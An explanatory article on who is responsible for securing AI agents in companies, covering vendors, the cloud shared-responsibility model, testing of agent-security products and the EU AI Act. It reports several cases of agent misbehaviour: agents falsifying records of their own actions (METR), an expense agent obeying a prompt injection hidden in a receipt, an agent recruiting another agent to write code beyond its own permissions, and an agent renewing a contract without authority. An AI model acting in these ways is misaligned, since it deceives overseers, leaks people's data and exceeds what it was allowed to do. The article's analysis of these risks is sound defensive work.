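METR's findings also complicate Kliger's advice on telemetry. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A company should therefore keep its records in a system that its agents cannot alter. OpenAI now advises businesses that their controls must work even when agents are "mistaken or misaligned", a higher standard than stopping an agent that an outsider has tricked.

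### Has anyone tested these products?

There appears to be no public, independent test of how many harmful actions Zenity's product stops, or how many legitimate ones it blocks. Zenity reports customer results on its product page, such as a 90% reduction in "security violations" at an unnamed consulting firm, but these don't measure either number.

Zenity often cites Gartner, which in April 2026 named it the company to beat in AI agent governance. In the passage Zenity quotes, Gartner's analysts praise Zenity's design, its "intent-aware detection" and customer interest. They may well be right, but they give no detection rate there, and Gartner tells readers in its disclaimer to treat its publications as opinions, not statements of fact.

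Tests of similar tools are a reason for caution. *AgentCanary* (2026) added three open-source runtime defences to agents running on five models. The defences sometimes made agents safer but less useful, and occasionally made the results worse. A commercial product might do better, but a buyer cannot assume that it will.

Better evidence may come from new testing guidelines by AMTSO, a standards body for security testing. AMTSO published a draft in June 2026 and approved a final version in September, and AMTSO (2026) said it looked forward to laboratories using them. Under the draft of *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), testers should follow the whole chain of actions, count false alarms, and confirm that each attack succeeds with the product switched off. Without that last check, a vendor could take credit for stopping attacks that the AI model would have refused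 by itself.

Until laboratories publish such tests, a company can run a rule in detection-only mode on real work to see how often the rule would have interrupted people. To find out how many harmful actions the rule would miss, the company also has to stage some attacks.

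## Who is responsible when a company's agent causes harm

Even a well-tested control will miss some harmful actions. Suppose the expense agent obeys the instruction hidden in a receipt and emails the staff's bank details to a stranger. The AI developer, the platform vendor, the company and the accountant could each have made this leak less likely. The developer trained a model that can't reliably tell an instruction from a document. The vendor may have chosen the default setting that let the agent run on its builder's login. The company let the agent handle bank details and send email. The accountant may never have told the security team about the agent.

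Kliger gives the company most of the work of preventing harm by its agents, but that doesn't settle who should pay when harm occurs. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) uses "responsibility" for carrying out a task or control, "accountability" for answering for the result, and "liability" for bearing the cost. A vendor can be responsible for a filter while its customer is accountable for what the agent does, and a contract may divide the cost differently.

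### From the cloud to low-code

Kliger's position comes from the shared responsibility model in cloud computing. When a company rents servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS looks after the building, the hardware and the software that divides each machine between customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the customer updates its own operating system, maintains its applications and configures the firewall. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. A company that rents finished software has less to secure than one that rents bare servers. According to SiliconANGLE, many early customers wrongly assumed that AWS protected whatever they stored with it.

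In *Addressing the Low-Code Security Elephant in the Room* (2021), Bargury asked how responsibility should be divided for low-code applications. He described such an application as a stack, with the infrastructure at the bottom, then the environment that runs the application, the application, and its data. He added the development tool as "Layer 0", because an intruder with access to it can undo everything the builder did to secure the application.

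Responsibility for the infrastructure is fairly easy to assign, since whoever hosts the servers secures them, but the application is harder. If an employee uses only the platform's standard parts, the company has to get the design, settings, logins and permissions right. If the company writes its own components, it must also test that code, and if it takes components from a marketplace, it must vet them.

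Even a component written by the vendor can become dangerous if a customer misuses it. Bargury found that some common database connectors offered both strict and flexible ways to send a query. A builder who uses a flexible one carelessly may let an outsider insert a database command through an ordinary form, an attack known as SQL injection. Both parties contributed to the flaw, since the vendor supplied the risky option and the builder chose it. Bargury concluded that there was "no simple answer" about how to divide responsibility, but that the customer still owned the application and its data.

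Kliger divided responsibility more simply a year later in an article for ITPro Today, *Why Low-Code/No-Code App Development Has Inherent Security Risks* (2022). He wrote that vendors must make sure nobody can hack their platforms. If an employee builds an app that shows administrator passwords to any user, or an automation that moves sensitive data to an uncontrolled location, the organisation must "track such threats and drive remediation".

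Kliger's rule makes sense for the automation, because a vendor can't know where a customer's payroll data belongs. It makes less sense for default settings, because the vendor could fix a bad default once for everybody. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that risky defaults caused some of the vulnerabilities at Zenity's largest customer. Under his rule, each customer has to find and fix bad defaults separately, and Zenity sells a service for doing that.

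### The same division for agents

Kliger doesn't appear to have published a division of responsibility like this for agents. But he has said that Zenity's low-code work carries over directly to them, so it is reasonable to consider how his 2022 argument would apply.

**Kliger's 2022 argument applied to an AI agent (not Kliger's own table)**

| Part | Vendor's job | Company's job |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it, test it and correct its behaviour | Choose a suitable model, if the platform offers a choice |
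| Platform | Keep intruders out and customers' data apart | Control who can build agents |
| Configuration | Provide settings and safe defaults | Check the settings and correct them |
| Permissions | Enforce the limits the company sets | Decide what the agent can reach |
| Data | Protect the data it stores | Decide what the agent may read and share |
| Use | Explain what the agent can't do reliably | Decide which jobs it gets and who checks its work |

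Most of this is familiar from low-code software. Microsoft (2026) warned that attackers were exploiting misconfigured agents, including those with weak authentication or that people had shared too widely, and a low-code expense app can have both faults. But a conventional low-code platform ran the steps that the app's builder had chosen, whereas an agent's model chooses the steps, and the company usually can't correct how it does so.

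### What the AI companies tell their customers

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that the person or organisation that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". When a provider runs the agent platform, OpenAI expects the provider to secure the service and keep customers separate. The business decides who may use the agent, what it can reach and when it needs approval. OpenAI also admits that the business may be unable to inspect parts of the infrastructure, even though it must answer for the system.

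Anthropic spreads the work more evenly. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment in which it runs. A weakness in any of these can undermine the others. Anthropic calls its own safeguards "not a guarantee" and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. It doesn't say who should be responsible if everyone chooses sensibly and the agent still causes harm.

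Microsoft usually assigns security duties for AI to whoever performs the task, so its own responsibility depends on the product. For finished products such as Microsoft Copilot, it accepts "operational responsibility for the full application stack", including the safety systems. For Azure AI, on which customers build their own applications, it shares the work of designing and integrating models. Customers who write agents with Microsoft's Agent Framework take on more responsibility. Jesse Liberty's *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development* (2026) summarises Microsoft's guidance as making developers ultimately responsible for keeping data flows secure.

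Charlie Bell, who led Microsoft's security division, went further in the company's *Beware of double agents*. He wanted every agent to have an identity, and someone in the organisation to be accountable for its "aligned behavior". That would be a demanding responsibility for an accounts department, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on training that the department had no part in. Bell also advised companies to use only agents trained to resist manipulation. But Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents on this, so a buyer would struggle to follow the advice.

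### Kliger's complaint about vendors

These companies divide the work largely as Kliger did in 2022. He wrote then that the leading platforms "are now designed with cybersecurity in mind", but he has since become more critical of vendors. In the Safety Detectives interview that Zenity republished, he accused them of "downplay[ing] the risks, just like they did in the early days of cloud". He said they claim to have the problem covered and leave customers to deal with the consequences.

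Kliger didn't name any vendors. His accusation poorly describes the guidance from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which discusses the risks at length, but it may be fairer to sales pitches. According to CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026), Microsoft was expanding its agent controls to "uniquely provide comprehensive control", a bold promise when several of those controls were still in preview.

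His point about the fallout is better supported. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how a breach of Drift, an AI chat agent from the company Salesloft, exposed more than 700 companies in ten days through stolen credentials. This was theft rather than a bad decision by an agent. Still, the affected companies could only have limited Drift's access to their systems, because someone else held the credentials.

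Kliger can consistently criticise vendors for leaving work to their customers and tell customers to do that work.

### Who owns the problem inside the company

Kliger thinks responsibility is also unclear inside companies. He told Safety Detectives that agent security doesn't fit an existing category, "so no one really 'owns' it yet". That is too sweeping, but Deloitte reports that only 21% of organisations say they have mature governance for agents. Deloitte also argues that no single department can manage the whole risk, because the risk involves security, legal compliance, finance and the business teams that use the agents. Zenity likewise divides the work between security staff, the people who run the platform and the employees who build agents. When so many people share the work, each can easily assume that someone else is monitoring the agents.

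An inventory can record an owner for each agent, but this only helps if the owner can make decisions about the agent. The expense agent's owner has to decide which claims it may pay and how much error the company can accept, so the head of accounts is a better choice than the accountant who built it or a security engineer. For this reason, SiliconANGLE recommends a business owner in addition to a technical one.

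OpenAI gives an example of what can happen when nobody has defined an agent's job. An agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it. A renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to make one, even if the supplier is on the approved list and the price is within the limit.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent. OpenAI points out that this takes two actions, because ending a task may not cancel a credential the agent has already passed to another service, and cancelling the credential doesn't stop work already under way. The head of accounts has a reason to keep a useful agent running, so security staff should be able to stop it without asking. They also need a product that lets them. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes a single switch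 that disconnects the company's Cowork agent from outside services for every user in an organisation. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no general switch of that kind and preferred to limit an agent's access from the start.

After an agent causes harm, the company needs records that connect the person who made the request with the agent, its task, what it did and what changed. If the expense agent runs on the accountant's login, an ordinary log may show only that the accountant emailed the bank details. Clinton warns that accountability becomes unclear when an agent uses a person's access in systems that the person isn't watching. The company also depends on the vendor for some of the evidence. In July 2026, Clinton acknowledged that Cowork's activity didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs, although customers could send a record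 of it to their own monitoring systems.

Good records also help people repair the damage. If the expense agent has paid 300 claims since it read the malicious receipt, someone in accounts has to check which ones were valid, because restoring a database won't show that. They also have to decide when the agent can start again.

### Answering for a model you cannot inspect

The cloud comparison may make customers responsible for a risk they cannot control. A customer who leaves a cloud firewall open can close it, but one whose agent follows instructions in a receipt can't retrain the model and often can't examine it. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* describes the AI in finished software as "effectively black-boxed".

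SQL injection, the attack in Bargury's database example, and prompt injection both pass off an attacker's command as ordinary data. A builder can reliably prevent SQL injection by using the strict kind of query, but agents have no equivalent setting. Kliger agrees that prompt injection isn't solvable, so he can't reasonably blame a customer for failing to solve it.

The model can also change after the company has approved it. theCUBE Research's *What Microsoft Build 2026 Means for AI Agent Security and Governance* (2026) argues that companies can no longer assess an application once and declare it safe, because models update continuously.

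Anthropic has seen this with one of its agents, which helps staff respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025, as Clinton recounts, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the human responder arrived. Without being asked, it messaged a second agent that could write code and got it to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

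Kliger doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but his published work suggests a reply. After Microsoft's Build conference in 2025, he wrote for Zenity that "we secure the agent itself - not just the model, prompt, or output". On this view, a company doesn't have to repair the model, because it can control the effects of the model's decisions. If the expense agent can't email outsiders, the instruction to email them fails whichever model the agent uses.

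Clinton draws a similar lesson from the incident. The new model behaved in a way nobody had planned, but the limits on its access and the human review still held. However, checking the agent's own permissions would not have revealed that it could get code written by asking another agent. The review that kept the code from going live was part of the second agent's process, so a company with looser rules for its coding agent might have had an untested change in production.

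The reply works when a company can put a firm limit between the model and the harm. It is much weaker for false expense claims, because the agent has to be able to pay claims. If an update makes the model worse at spotting forged receipts, the company can check more claims by hand or switch the agent off, but it can't correct the fault and may not notice it until it has lost money. It would be fairer for the vendor to announce such changes, let customers test them first, and bear some of the cost when the model's behaviour rather than the customer's settings caused the loss. The two sides would still have to establish the cause, and the vendor may hold much of the evidence.

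### Microsoft's tools or an independent firm's

Companies can get the controls they are responsible for from the vendor that runs the agents or from an independent firm such as Zenity. Microsoft expanded its controls at its Build conference in June 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), the registry in Agent 365 lists unmanaged agents that its security tools discover, including more than 20 types that run on employees' machines. Administrators can block common ways of running OpenClaw, one of those local agents. Another product, Purview, logs what agents do and is meant to stop them from leaking data. Several of these features were in preview or not yet available.

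This overlaps with much of what Zenity sells. Zenity argues that a company needs "one policy, not five vendor dashboards", and shouldn't assume that the platform vendor has already checked its agents. The dashboard argument is now weaker, because Microsoft's announcement also covered coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers can connect agents built on any AI platform to Agent 365. But managing all of its agents there would make a company more dependent on Microsoft. Security Point Break (2026) asks whether customers will see routing every agent through one vendor as governance or lock-in.

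Zenity's other point is stronger, because a platform vendor has little reason to publicise flaws in its own product, while an independent firm has reason to find as many as possible. Zenity announced in August 2026 that its researchers had found a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. However, Zenity is not fully independent of Microsoft, whose venture fund is an investor. Zenity's software can also block an action in Copilot Studio only through a connection that Microsoft provides and controls.

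Companies can use both built-in tools and independent products. Enterprise Security Tech reported that Sarah Bird, Microsoft's product chief for responsible AI, has praised Zenity's integration. A company whose agents all run on Microsoft's software could reasonably start with the built-in tools and pay outsiders to test them. A company with agents on five platforms has a better reason to buy an independent product. Either way, the head of accounts has to decide which claims the agent should pay.

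### What law adds to contract

A contract can settle who pays when an agent causes a loss. In a discussion published by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Diane Moss favoured clauses that assign liability if an agent acts outside its permissions. Such a clause wouldn't cover the false expense claim, which the agent had permission to pay. A contract between a company and its vendor can't take away the rights of anyone who didn't sign it, such as the supplier whose prices the procurement agent leaked.

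The EU's AI Act creates duties that don't depend on such a contract. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, providers must manage the risks, document the system and design it so people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties would make parts of Kliger's advice compulsory, but only for some agents. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that pays expenses probably would not. A company that builds its own screening agent on a general platform could also have to meet the provider's duties.

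An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Zenity wants more rules for agents. In an undated post, the company said that agentic AI largely lacked legislation and security standards, and that Zenity was contributing to policy discussions in Washington through a partner, OpenPolicy. Zenity has useful expertise, but it could also profit from standards that require the controls it sells.

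California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state accuses two OpenAI entities of breaking its Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 for every proven violation of the competition law. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

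In this case, OpenAI was testing its own agents, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a vendor and a business customer. The suit is more relevant to Kliger's claim that vendors downplay risks. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the state proves that OpenAI misled the public about safety, other vendors will have a legal reason to be more candid with their customers.
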